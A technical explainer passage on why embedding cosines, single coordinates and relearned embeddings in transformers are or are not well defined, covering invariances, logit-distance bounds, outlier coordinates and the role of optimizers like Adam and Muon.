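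If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is also parallel in every model with the same outputs, once we ignore the directions that have no effect. Researchers often see these parallels in plots of whole vectors, although equal outputs alone don't guarantee them there. Marconato and colleagues infer that trained models have little distortion in the unused directions. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours solutions with little distortion.

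### Changing a cosine without changing a logit

Suppose tokens A, B and C have unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity of A and B is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so is that of B and C. If we multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 and divide the second gain of the final normalisation by 10, the two changes cancel in every dot product that produces a logit. The same is true if we use 0.1 instead of 10.

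| Second coordinate multiplied by | Second gain | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of B and C | Logits of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.265, 1.897, 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1.265, 1.897, 0.632 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.265, 1.897, 0.632 |

The logits are for the normalised vector (1.265, 0.632), but they would also match for any other vector. B's nearest neighbour is C in the second row and A in the third, so a token's nearest neighbours can be as arbitrary as the cosine.

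A model with tied embeddings allows this stretch only after someone gives it a separate unembedding.

The shared vector c can change cosines too. Subtracting (1, 0.5) from every unembedding vector turns A into (0, −0.5) and B into (0, 0.5), so their cosine falls from 0.71 to −1, while the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from all of them, called centring, removes this freedom but doesn't remove the stretches.

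### How word embeddings ran into the same problem

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector without using a transformer. Researchers often rank these embeddings by how well their cosines match human ratings of word similarity. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that the training objectives depend only on the product UV, where V holds the word vectors and U holds the context vectors. Replacing V with CV and U with UC⁻¹ therefore gives an equally good solution for any invertible matrix C, but the cosines stay the same only if C is a rotation, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

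Carrington and colleagues tested how much this matters on public embeddings with 300 coordinates. On WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs, the Pearson correlation between cosines and human ratings was 0.652 for word2vec and 0.603 for GloVe. They replaced each embedding with an equivalent one whose coordinates were uncorrelated and equally large on average. The correlation fell to 0.588 for word2vec and rose to 0.637 for GloVe, which reversed their ranking.

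The reversal depends on the measure. With Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, word2vec stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.099 to 0.004. Word2vec also led on a second test, SimLex-999, both before and after the change.

Carrington and colleagues also searched for the 300 scale factors that gave the best score. These factors raised word2vec's Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.797 on WordSim-353 and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999. They fitted and tested the factors on the same word pairs, so the embeddings may be no better on new words. But the result shows how much a score can change while the training objective stays the same.

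Random choices also gave a wide range of scores. Of 1,000 randomly changed versions of the GloVe vectors, some scored higher than the original, but most scored lower. Training therefore seems to find solutions that do better than average on this test, even though the training objective has the same value for every version.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show how the penalty on large weights affects the choice. They studied linear recommender models, which learn vectors for users and for items, such as films, and use dot products to predict what each user will like. They compared two common penalties:

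- If the penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, stretching the axes of one and shrinking those of the other costs nothing. The cosines are then arbitrary.
- If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, stretching changes the penalty. Only rotations are free, so the cosines are unique.

With the first penalty, when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted stretch makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Another gives entirely different similarities, although both versions make the same predictions. Steck and colleagues saw the same problem with shorter vectors in a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items, divided into five known groups. Three reasonable choices of scale gave very different similarities between items.

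Weight decay, which penalises each of a transformer's matrices separately, resembles the second penalty, so the scale of the axes in a trained transformer is unlikely to be completely arbitrary. But a unique cosine isn't necessarily a good measure of meaning, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether their unique solution gives the best similarities. They expect the same problem or a worse one in deep models, because different layers can have different penalties.

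### Two conventions for cosines

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the real fault is a failure to normalise. If a model requires all its vectors to have length 1, its axes generally can't be stretched, because stretching would change those lengths. This requirement has to be part of the model, because normalising the vectors after ordinary dot-product training doesn't help. Cosine similarity already divides each vector by its length, and it still gave both 0.10 and 0.995 in the example.

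RMSNorm provides such a rule for the final vectors. Once the gains are folded into the unembedding, every final vector has length √d, ignoring the small constant ε. A linear map that keeps enough vectors at this length must be a rotation. With 512 coordinates, guaranteeing this requires at least 131,328 vectors in general position, which a modest amount of text can supply. The outputs then determine the centred unembedding vectors up to a rotation, so the cosines between them are well defined. In the example, folding the gains turns all three versions back into the first, where the cosine between A and B is 0.71 before centring.

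Another option is to ask whether two tokens' logits rise and fall together across a set of texts. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the final vectors over those texts, the covariance of the logits of a and b is

g(a)ᵀ Σ g(b).

A linear map A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ and each g into A⁻ᵀg, so the A's cancel in the covariance of two logits. Dividing this covariance by the two logits' standard deviations gives their correlation. The correlation equals the cosine of the unembedding vectors after whitening, which means choosing coordinates in which the final vectors spread equally in all directions. Steck and colleagues similarly recommend computing cosines for recommender models from the predictions instead of the learned vectors.

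Folding and whitening generally give different cosines. Folding relies on the model's design, whereas whitening relies on the chosen texts. A paper that reports cosines should state which method it used and, for whitening, which texts. Both methods require centring the unembedding first.

### Models with nearly equal outputs

The theorem requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities does not guarantee that their vectors are nearly equivalent.

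The construction uses two dimensions and four tokens, A, B, C and D. In the first model, their unembedding vectors lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, all with length ρ. Each text has one correct next token, and its final vector has length 1 and points in the direction of that token's unembedding vector. The second model is the same except that the unembedding vectors of B and C are swapped, and the final vectors of the texts they follow move with them.

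No linear map turns the first arrangement into the second. A and C are opposite in the first model, and any linear map would keep them opposite, but they are at right angles in the second model.

The predictions can still be almost the same. When the next token should be A, the first model's logits for A, B, C and D are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, and the second model's are ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. When ρ is 3, both models give A a probability of 90.7 per cent, and the KL divergence is 0.13. Raising ρ to 10 without changing the final vectors brings both probabilities of A close to 1 and reduces the divergence to 0.0005. The models still disagree about B and C, but both tokens are now so unlikely that the disagreement adds little to the divergence.

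Nielsen and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. As they increased the length of the unembedding vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the similarity of the final vectors by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set of vectors exactly into the other. The correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

They found a similar swap in image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. In one model, the truck cluster was between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy it was between automobiles and horses. The models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Similar performance therefore doesn't guarantee similar vectors. The two models' outputs weren't close, though, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the evidence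 that vectors can differ even when outputs are nearly equal comes from the constructed models.

Larger networks may be less prone to this. On a simple artificial task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar final vectors across training runs. Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models came closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and longer training.

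### Comparing logits instead

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a distance between logits. For each text, they centre the logits, subtract one model's from the other's and sum the squared differences over all tokens. The average over texts is the squared logit distance, D². In the four-token example, D rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. D weights unlikely tokens as much as likely ones, so it detects the swap.

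A small D guarantees similar final vectors:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ).

Here d is the number of coordinates and μ is the smallest variance of the centred logits along any of the d directions available to the model. The bound holds because logits are a linear function of the final vector, so if two models' logits nearly agree, a linear map can nearly recover one model's final vectors from the other's. The recovery is least reliable in directions that barely affect the logits, which is why a small μ weakens the bound.

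For a model with 512 coordinates, 50,000 tokens and a μ of 1, the bound guarantees a correlation of 0.9 only if D² is at most 51.2, which means a typical difference of about 0.03 per logit. That is a strict requirement for two separately trained models. If they don't meet it, their vectors could still be that closely correlated, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The KL divergence gives a bound only if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ. In that case,

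D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. In practice it would be far larger, because language models give many tokens almost no probability. So although Fehlauer and colleagues' KL divergences between seeds are good evidence about how predictions differ, they can't show whether the final vectors match.

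The same paper tests the practical effect through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. On an artificial dataset with seven classes, all the students classified 99.9 per cent of examples correctly. But those trained to match the teacher's probabilities under the KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.58, compared with 0.999 for those trained to match its logits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the correlation was about 0.52 for students trained on probabilities and 0.77 for those trained on logits.

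In a third test, on bird images, the researchers checked whether linear probes could still recover attributes such as crest colour from the students' final vectors. Probes on the KL-trained students did only slightly better than the 3 per cent expected from guessing, while probes on the logit-trained students came much closer to the teacher's accuracy. But the logit-trained students also had lower KL divergence on the bird images and the artificial data, so they may have imitated the teacher better overall. None of these experiments used language models.

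Nielsen and colleagues also warn against comparing two models' final vectors and unembeddings separately. Each comparison can give a perfect canonical correlation even when the models make different predictions, because the two linear maps may not match. If A maps one model's final vectors to the other's, A⁻ᵀ has to map the centred unembedding vectors for the predictions to be the same.

### Which quantities survive which changes

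These theorems apply only to the final vectors and the unembedding. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe the same question for earlier layers as an open problem. For those layers, an analyst can use the known symmetries to rule a quantity out, but can't assume that no other changes preserve the model's outputs.

The table below shows what happens to seven common quantities and the correlation between logits when a linear change to the final vectors comes with the matching change to the unembedding. The last column covers adding the same vector to every token's unembedding. The first five rows describe the unembedding vectors. The Gram matrix contains all their dot products with each other. Their rank is the number of independent directions they span, and their effective rank estimates how many of those directions hold most of the spread. Stretching an axis by a nonzero factor doesn't change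 the rank, but it can lower the effective rank by making one direction dominate.

The row for probes assumes that the probe reads the final vectors and is trained with enough data and no penalty on large weights. With the usual penalty on squared weights, rotating the vectors doesn't change the probe's accuracy, but stretching an axis can, because the probe then needs larger or smaller weights to give the same answer.

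| Quantity | Reordering and sign flips | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Same vector added to every unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinate | Yes, but its number and sign can change | No | No | No | No |
| Cosine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gram matrix | Yes | Yes | Up to one overall factor | No | No |
| Rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can change by one |
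| Effective rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Linear-probe accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the differences between tokens |
| Correlation of two tokens' centred logits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

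## Judging structure that lines up with single coordinates

In trained models, a few coordinates often have enormous values. We might instead expect a model to spread its information evenly over all its coordinates, since rotations can mix them without changing its output. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, recorded the residual streams of several large open models. In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceeded 1,000 at the first token of a text, and coordinate 1423 was also unusually large at most other tokens.

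Researchers call a basis privileged when its individual axes behave differently from randomly chosen directions. Learned gains make the axes somewhat privileged, but they alone don't explain the extreme values along them. Anyone who finds a pattern in a single coordinate needs to know whether the axis reflects the training text or the training procedure.

### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues studied this in a model with about 200 million parameters and vectors of 1,280 coordinates. They first counted outliers, meaning values above 6 or below −6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

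Because any such threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread. For one token's vector, with coordinates h₁ to h_d and average m, it is:

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − m)⁴ / (average of (hᵢ − m)²)²

Both averages run over the coordinates of a single vector. The researchers then average the result over many tokens.

A random direction has a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the same as a normal distribution. We can draw one by taking d independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescaling the resulting vector. Rescaling multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the kurtosis doesn't change. If we ignore the small average m, the exact expected value is 3d/(d + 2), or about 2.99 for 512 coordinates. The sum of several random directions also has normally distributed coordinates, so a model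 that represents each feature by a random direction should also score about 3.

Suppose instead that 511 coordinates come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last one is 20, which gives a kurtosis of about 99. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, adding roughly 0.9 to the size of each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same drop when they rotated their model's vectors. A rotated copy is a good control for any claim about axes because rotation preserves every length and angle.

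Some papers report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0.

A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the basis is unprivileged. Suppose each coordinate is −√3, 0 or √3, with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The average square is 1 and the average fourth power is 3, so the kurtosis is 3. Yet the axes are special, since a random direction would give many other values. The test would also miss a coordinate that tracked tense perfectly but whose values were of ordinary size.

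Small departures of kurtosis from 3 are also weak evidence, because the kurtosis of a random vector with 512 coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Averaging over tokens barely reduces this variation if one shared direction dominates all their vectors.

### Testing normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the outliers, because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single gain and no mean subtraction. The new model performed as well as the old one and its outliers were at least as extreme, so LayerNorm was not the cause in this model.

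Rounding was another possible reason for structure to line up with single coordinates. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating the finished model should make its predictions worse. As the opening section described, rotation barely changed the loss, so the model didn't need its original axes to make accurate predictions. Rounding may still have affected the gradients during training.

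To test that, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation to read from the stream and its inverse to write back. In the other, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models trained as well as the original, so training doesn't depend on a privileged basis in the residual stream.

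The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in both models. But in the layers' own coordinates, the outliers reappeared in the model with the shared rotation. The model with independent rotations had only slight traces of them, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and become large only when the layers share those coordinates.

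This was strong evidence against rounding, and it pointed to Adam, which adjusts each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional because they hadn't tried another optimizer.

### One update step with SGD and Adam

An optimizer changes the weights using the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times a small learning rate η from the weights. Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is.

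An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the problem simply rotates every step it takes. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof for SGD. If f is the loss at weights w, the rotated problem has weights Rw and loss f(Rᵀw). Its gradient is R∇f(w), so the updated weights are

Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the old result rotated by R. Momentum, which adds in past gradients, doesn't affect this because all of those gradients rotate too.

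Adam fails at the first step. Its running estimates then contain only one gradient, so it divides each entry of that gradient by the entry's absolute value (plus a tiny constant), leaving only the sign. The table shows this for a gradient of (2, 1), a rotation of 60 degrees and a learning rate of 1.

| | Gradient | SGD step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
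| Rotated problem | (0.134, 2.232) | (−0.134, −2.232) | (−1, −1) |
| Rotated problem, turned back | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1.366, 0.366) |

Adam now moves the second weight in the opposite direction, although the problem is the same.

Adam does keep a smaller symmetry, equivariance under signed permutations. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering the coordinates also reorders their squares, and that squaring removes any sign flips. Signed permutations are also the changes that are harmless in an RMSNorm model with separate gains.

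Muon, a newer optimizer, is fully equivariant. It factors the gradient matrix as ASBᵀ, where the columns of A and B are perpendicular directions and S only stretches, and uses ABᵀ as the update. If a rotation R changes the gradient to RASBᵀ, the update becomes RABᵀ.

Singh tested several optimizers on pairs of small transformers learning addition modulo 47. The two models in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated queries and keys in every attention head. Singh then trained both on the same data in the same order. Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about 10⁻⁷, to show how far two models would diverge from rounding alone.

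With SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the perturbed ones. With Adam, the logits within each rotated pair differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as in the perturbed pairs. By the end, their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. The rotation doesn't change these products, so Adam had taken two equivalent models to different solutions. With Muon, the rotated pairs also separated eventually, but no more than the perturbed pairs did.

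Adam also benefits from the usual axes. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by rotating each gradient, computing Adam's step in the rotated axes and rotating the step back. When the rotation mixed all the weights in the model, training took 16 per cent longer. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same output neuron did no harm. In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing theories don't fully explain this sensitivity, and suggest that the orthogonality of Adam's updates may explain it.

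### Changing the optimizer and the gains

The most direct test is to train the same model with both optimizers. In the 12-million-parameter TinyStories model from the opening section, Adam was clearly responsible for the high excess kurtosis, which rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum, even after SGD had trained long enough to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They gave each normalisation layer a single gain and changed the softmax in attention so that a head could attend to nothing. The ordinary kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which divides the gradient as Adam does but has no momentum. With SGD, which they trained for eight times as long, it was 5.0 with momentum and 3.2 without.

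They also built OrthoAdam, which performs Adam's calculations in randomly rotated coordinates. It reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 with almost no loss in performance. But when they restored separate gains, the kurtosis rose to 381 with RMSNorm and 188 with LayerNorm. Restoring the ordinary softmax alone raised it to 323. So changing the optimizer doesn't reliably prevent outliers when separate gains are present, though Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can also form without those gains.

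Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, varying the optimizer, the gains and the treatment of embeddings. Some models had an extra learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding, to spread any outliers from the embeddings over all the coordinates.

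| Optimizer for most weights | Optimizer for embeddings | Gains | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Separate | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | Separate | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

Switching most of the weights to Muon made little difference on its own. Outliers disappeared only when the model also had single gains and the extra matrices. Park and colleagues then trained this design on 1 trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed near zero throughout.

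The second row matters most for current models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers typically combine Muon with Adam, using Adam for embeddings and biases. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model has no privileged basis just because its developers used Muon.

Adam's settings matter too. In experiments with 130-million-parameter models, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grew more slowly with a lower learning rate or with a larger value of the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its update.

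### Why independent runs can have random orientations

Suppose we train a model twice from independent random starts and look for the rotation Q that brings the first model's embeddings as close as possible to the second's. This is called the Procrustes fit. Every rotation is equally likely to be the best fit if three conditions hold:

- **The architecture is rotation-symmetric.** Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match, which we can write as R·w, leaves the output the same. This is true of RMSNorm with no gains or a single gain.
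- **The optimizer is equivariant.** SGD qualifies, with or without momentum and the usual weight decay.
- **The starting weights favour no direction.** The starts w₀ and R·w₀ must be equally likely. Independent draws from one normal distribution satisfy this. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points out that uniform draws from a fixed interval don't, because they fill a cube whose faces line up with the axes.

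If two runs use the same data in the same order, but one starts from w₀ and the other from R·w₀, the second run's first gradient is the first run's gradient rotated by R. After one step, the second run's weights are therefore R·w₁. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the first run ends at w_T and the second at R·w_T. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this kind of induction for rotations of a network's input. Here the rotation acts on the residual stream, so the text doesn't change.

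The two starts were equally likely, so the two finished models are too. If we keep the first model from our original pair fixed and rotate the second by R, the best fit changes from Q to RQ. Q and RQ must therefore be equally likely for every R. Only the uniform distribution over rotations, called the Haar distribution, has this property.

The argument holds for any text, even if both runs train on it in the same order, provided that their starting weights are independent and the best fit is unique. If the runs shared their starting weights, we couldn't rotate one without rotating the other, and the argument would fail.

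With 512 coordinates, the cosine between a token's embeddings in the two models would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. A random-looking rotation between such models is therefore expected from their starting weights and is not evidence about language or learning. It also doesn't show that the models learned the same thing, because two unrelated sets of embeddings still have a best-fitting rotation, even if the fit is poor.

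### What changes with Adam and learned gains

With Adam or separate gains, the same argument works only for signed permutations. The starting weights must be independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, and the gains must all start at the same value. For an RMSNorm model, Q and SQ are then equally likely for every signed permutation S, so coordinate 17 of one model is no more likely to match coordinate 17 of the other than to match any other coordinate there.

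But Q no longer has to be uniformly random. Suppose each model has one very large coordinate, and the two coordinates serve the same function. Q might then have an entry near 1 or −1 linking them, whereas the entries of a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions are typically around 0.044 in magnitude. For models trained with Adam, such as the Pythia models that McCann compared, we can only find out whether the rotations are uniformly random by measuring them.

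LayerNorm is another exception because it singles out the all-ones direction in every model. Even with a single gain and an equivariant optimizer, the argument covers only rotations of the remaining dimensions.

The largest coordinates seem to differ between runs. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three seeds of Pythia-410m at the token with the most extreme values. The top three coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. They also trained two 51-million-parameter models, which shared one of their top three coordinates. With 512 coordinates, that would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

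The choice of coordinates is stable within a run. In one Pythia-410m model, the final top three were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. McClendon and colleagues traced this persistence partly to Adam. The gradients alone were too weak to sustain the large coordinates against weight decay, but Adam's division amplified them enough.

### Making a claim about one coordinate

A coordinate can have a real function even if the optimizer determined its position. Models often direct a lot of attention to an attention sink, a token with little content that is usually the first. When McClendon and colleagues removed the three largest surviving coordinates from Pythia-410m at step 16,000, attention to the sink fell by 0.08. Removing random coordinates had a negligible effect.

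Qiu and colleagues propose that very large coordinates have another function, which is to control the scale of the rest of the vector. A very large coordinate raises the root mean square, so normalisation shrinks all the others. In a vector with 511 coordinates of size 1 and one of 100, normalisation reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.22. The large one becomes 22, but a gain of 0.006, a value they observed for such coordinates, cuts it to 0.13. When they capped activations at 100 during the training of a 2-billion-parameter model, training failed.

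These results support the claim that particular coordinates affect a particular trained model, but not that other models use the same coordinates or that the function has to line up with a single coordinate. Park and colleagues' model without outliers predicted text slightly better than the version trained with Adam before compression, and it still had attention sinks.

A researcher who finds that coordinate 17 tracks tense better than random directions can therefore report this as a fact about the model studied. Training with other seeds can show whether the pattern recurs, as long as the researcher searches every coordinate and not just number 17. To test whether the optimizer or the gains produced the alignment, the researcher has to retrain with an equivariant optimizer for every weight, including the embeddings, and a single gain in each normalisation layer. If the retrained model still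 tracks tense but no single coordinate stands out, the alignment came from the original training setup.

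## Learning the embeddings again and interpreting what comes back

Retraining a whole model changes both its embeddings and the layers that use them. To separate the two changes, a researcher can freeze one part of the model (leave its weights unchanged) and train the rest. The attention, MLP and normalisation layers between the embedding and the unembedding are called the body.

### What each design holds in place

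Researchers have used four designs:

- Freeze a trained body and relearn the embeddings from random values. The body's weights hold the coordinate system in place, so a researcher can compare new and old vectors without fitting a rotation. Agreement shows that the body and the text together determine the embeddings, but not that the text alone does. Disagreement can mean that several embeddings work equally well, or only that training stopped too early.
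- Retrain everything from a new seed. Nothing fixes the orientation of the residual stream, apart from any preference that Adam and the gains create for single axes, so only quantities that survive rotation can agree or disagree in an informative way.
- Freeze arbitrary embeddings and train the body. The chosen vectors fix the coordinates of the input. They never change, so there are no relearned vectors to compare, and the informative result is how well the model predicts. This shows whether a model needs learned embeddings.
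- Freeze a random body and train the embeddings, usually along with the unembedding. The random weights hold the axes in place. Good predictions show how much the embeddings can achieve on their own, and any structure in them must have arisen without help from a trained body.

### Why a frozen body fixes the axes

Rotating a model's embeddings is harmless only if someone also changes each reading matrix from W_in to W_in Rᵀ. A frozen body rules this out. A layer that used to compute W_in N(h) now computes W_in R N(h), and the two are equal for every h only if

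W_in R = W_in.

The rotation R must therefore leave unchanged every direction that the layer reads. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP has 3,072 neurons, each reading one direction in a 768-dimensional space. Those directions normally span the whole space, in which case R must be the identity.

In the three-token model from the opening section, relearning the embedding of "the" with the unembedding frozen gives back the original vector, (2, 1). If we first rotate the unembedding by 60 degrees, relearning gives (0.134, 2.232) instead.

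Relearning therefore recovers whatever axes the frozen part uses, even arbitrary ones. If coordinate 17 tracked tense in the original embeddings and does so again after relearning, the second result is not independent confirmation that the axis matters, because the frozen body imposed the same axis both times.

### Directions that barely affect the loss

Relearning the embeddings with the model's body frozen determines only the parts of them that affect the loss. In the three-token counterexample of Marconato and colleagues, the first coordinate of the final vector doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero. If that coordinate starts at 7, plain SGD leaves it at 7.

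Most directions have some effect on the loss, but it can be tiny. Near the best value x*, the loss along a direction is roughly ½λ(x − x*)² plus a constant, where λ is the curvature. Each SGD step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps

x_T − x* = (1 − ηλ)^T (x₀ − x*).

With a learning rate of 0.1, 1,000 steps remove practically all of the starting error along a direction with curvature 1, but only 0.1 per cent of it along a direction with curvature 0.00001. The model predicts well because the second direction barely affects the loss, but the value along that direction is still mostly the random number it started with.

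These leftovers lower the similarity between runs. Suppose we relearn a token's vector twice from independent starts, and half of each vector's squared length is left over from its start. Even if the learned parts are identical, the leftovers are nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.5. A cosine that low could therefore occur even when the two runs agree completely on everything that affects the predictions.

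To check how much of a relearned embedding is left over from its random starting values, a researcher can save those values and measure how closely each final vector resembles its starting vector. Averaging several relearned copies also helps, because independent leftovers partly cancel. If every run started from the same random values, the leftovers would match, making the embeddings look better determined than they are.

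The optimizer affects how much remains. Weight decay gradually shrinks the leftovers towards zero. With Adam, a small but consistent gradient can move a weight by nearly the full learning rate at each step.

Rare tokens need extra care. With untied embeddings, the input vector of a token that never occurs in the training text gets no gradient, so it is just left over from initialization. If the embeddings are tied, the vector does get a gradient, because the model also has to learn not to predict that token.

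### GPT-2 small in Dutch and Italian

*As Good as New* (de Vries and Nissim, 2021) is an early example of training new embeddings for a frozen trained body. The goal was an inexpensive way to build language models for Dutch and Italian. De Vries and Nissim replaced the vocabulary of the English GPT-2 small with a Dutch or Italian one, gave each new token a random vector, and trained only these vectors. Because GPT-2 ties its embeddings, the same vectors also formed the unembedding.

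The new models had a perplexity of 44.2 on Italian test text and 48.9 on Dutch. An Italian model of the same size that other researchers had trained from scratch scored 106.8.

De Vries and Nissim then looked for the tokens whose new vectors were closest to the original English ones. The closest to "while" were "mentre" in Italian and "terwijl" in Dutch, and the closest to "clothes" were "vestiti" and "kleren", all correct translations. In a random sample of 200 aligned tokens, they judged 85 per cent of the Italian matches and 89 per cent of the Dutch ones to be correct.

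This comparison used no fitted rotation. If the new vectors had been oriented at random, the closest token would have been little better than a random draw from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The result is therefore strong evidence that the frozen body fixed the axes. The exact percentages are less certain, because the authors judged the matches themselves and reported no control with randomly paired tokens. A match between languages also does not show that relearning the English embeddings would return the original English vectors.

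The same procedure worked badly on GPT-2 medium, with perplexities of 81.2 for Italian and 185.0 for Dutch. The authors suggest that training stopped too early or settled on a poor solution. Training can fail to find good embeddings even when the frozen body determines where they lie.

They also tried mapping the small model's new vectors into the medium model's space, using the English tokens that both models share to fit the map. A Procrustes fit preserved neighbours best, keeping an average of 61 per cent of a token's 1,000 nearest English neighbours, compared with 56 per cent for an unrestricted linear map. But the medium model's perplexity on Dutch was about 5 trillion with the Procrustes vectors and 294 with the linear map. Giving all 30,000 tokens equal probability would result in a perplexity of 30,000. Embeddings can therefore have plausible neighbours and still be useless to a particular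 model body. The Procrustes vectors may have had the wrong scale, since a Procrustes fit cannot change their lengths.

### Models whose embeddings never learn

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, froze the embeddings instead and trained the rest of the model. Each token's vector came from a picture of its characters, which Bochkov shrank to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis. The resulting vectors grouped tokens by length instead of meaning. Even so, the loss of a 500-million-parameter model fell almost exactly as it did in a matching model with learned embeddings.

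Bochkov then also removed the information about characters by replacing the pictures with random black and white pixels in a 200-million-parameter model. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. A transformer can therefore learn from vectors that only distinguish one token from another.

In the same paper, Bochkov makes the stronger claim that frozen embeddings improve reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the frozen model scored 22.29 per cent and the ordinary one 11.37. Bochkov attributes the gap to interference in ordinary embeddings, which have to represent both a token's form and its meaning. But guessing would score 25 per cent, and neither model did better than that, so the gap is not evidence about reasoning.

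*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, May 2026) replaced the pictures with each token's number written in binary. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so 16 bits were enough. Token 13, for example, is 1 + 4 + 8, so its code is 1, 0, 1, 1 followed by twelve zeros. Repeating the code 64 times fills the model's 1,024 coordinates.

Cosines between these vectors carry no information about language. Token 5 has two active bits and token 13 has those two plus one more, so their cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82. This value is the same before and after training, whatever the two tokens mean.

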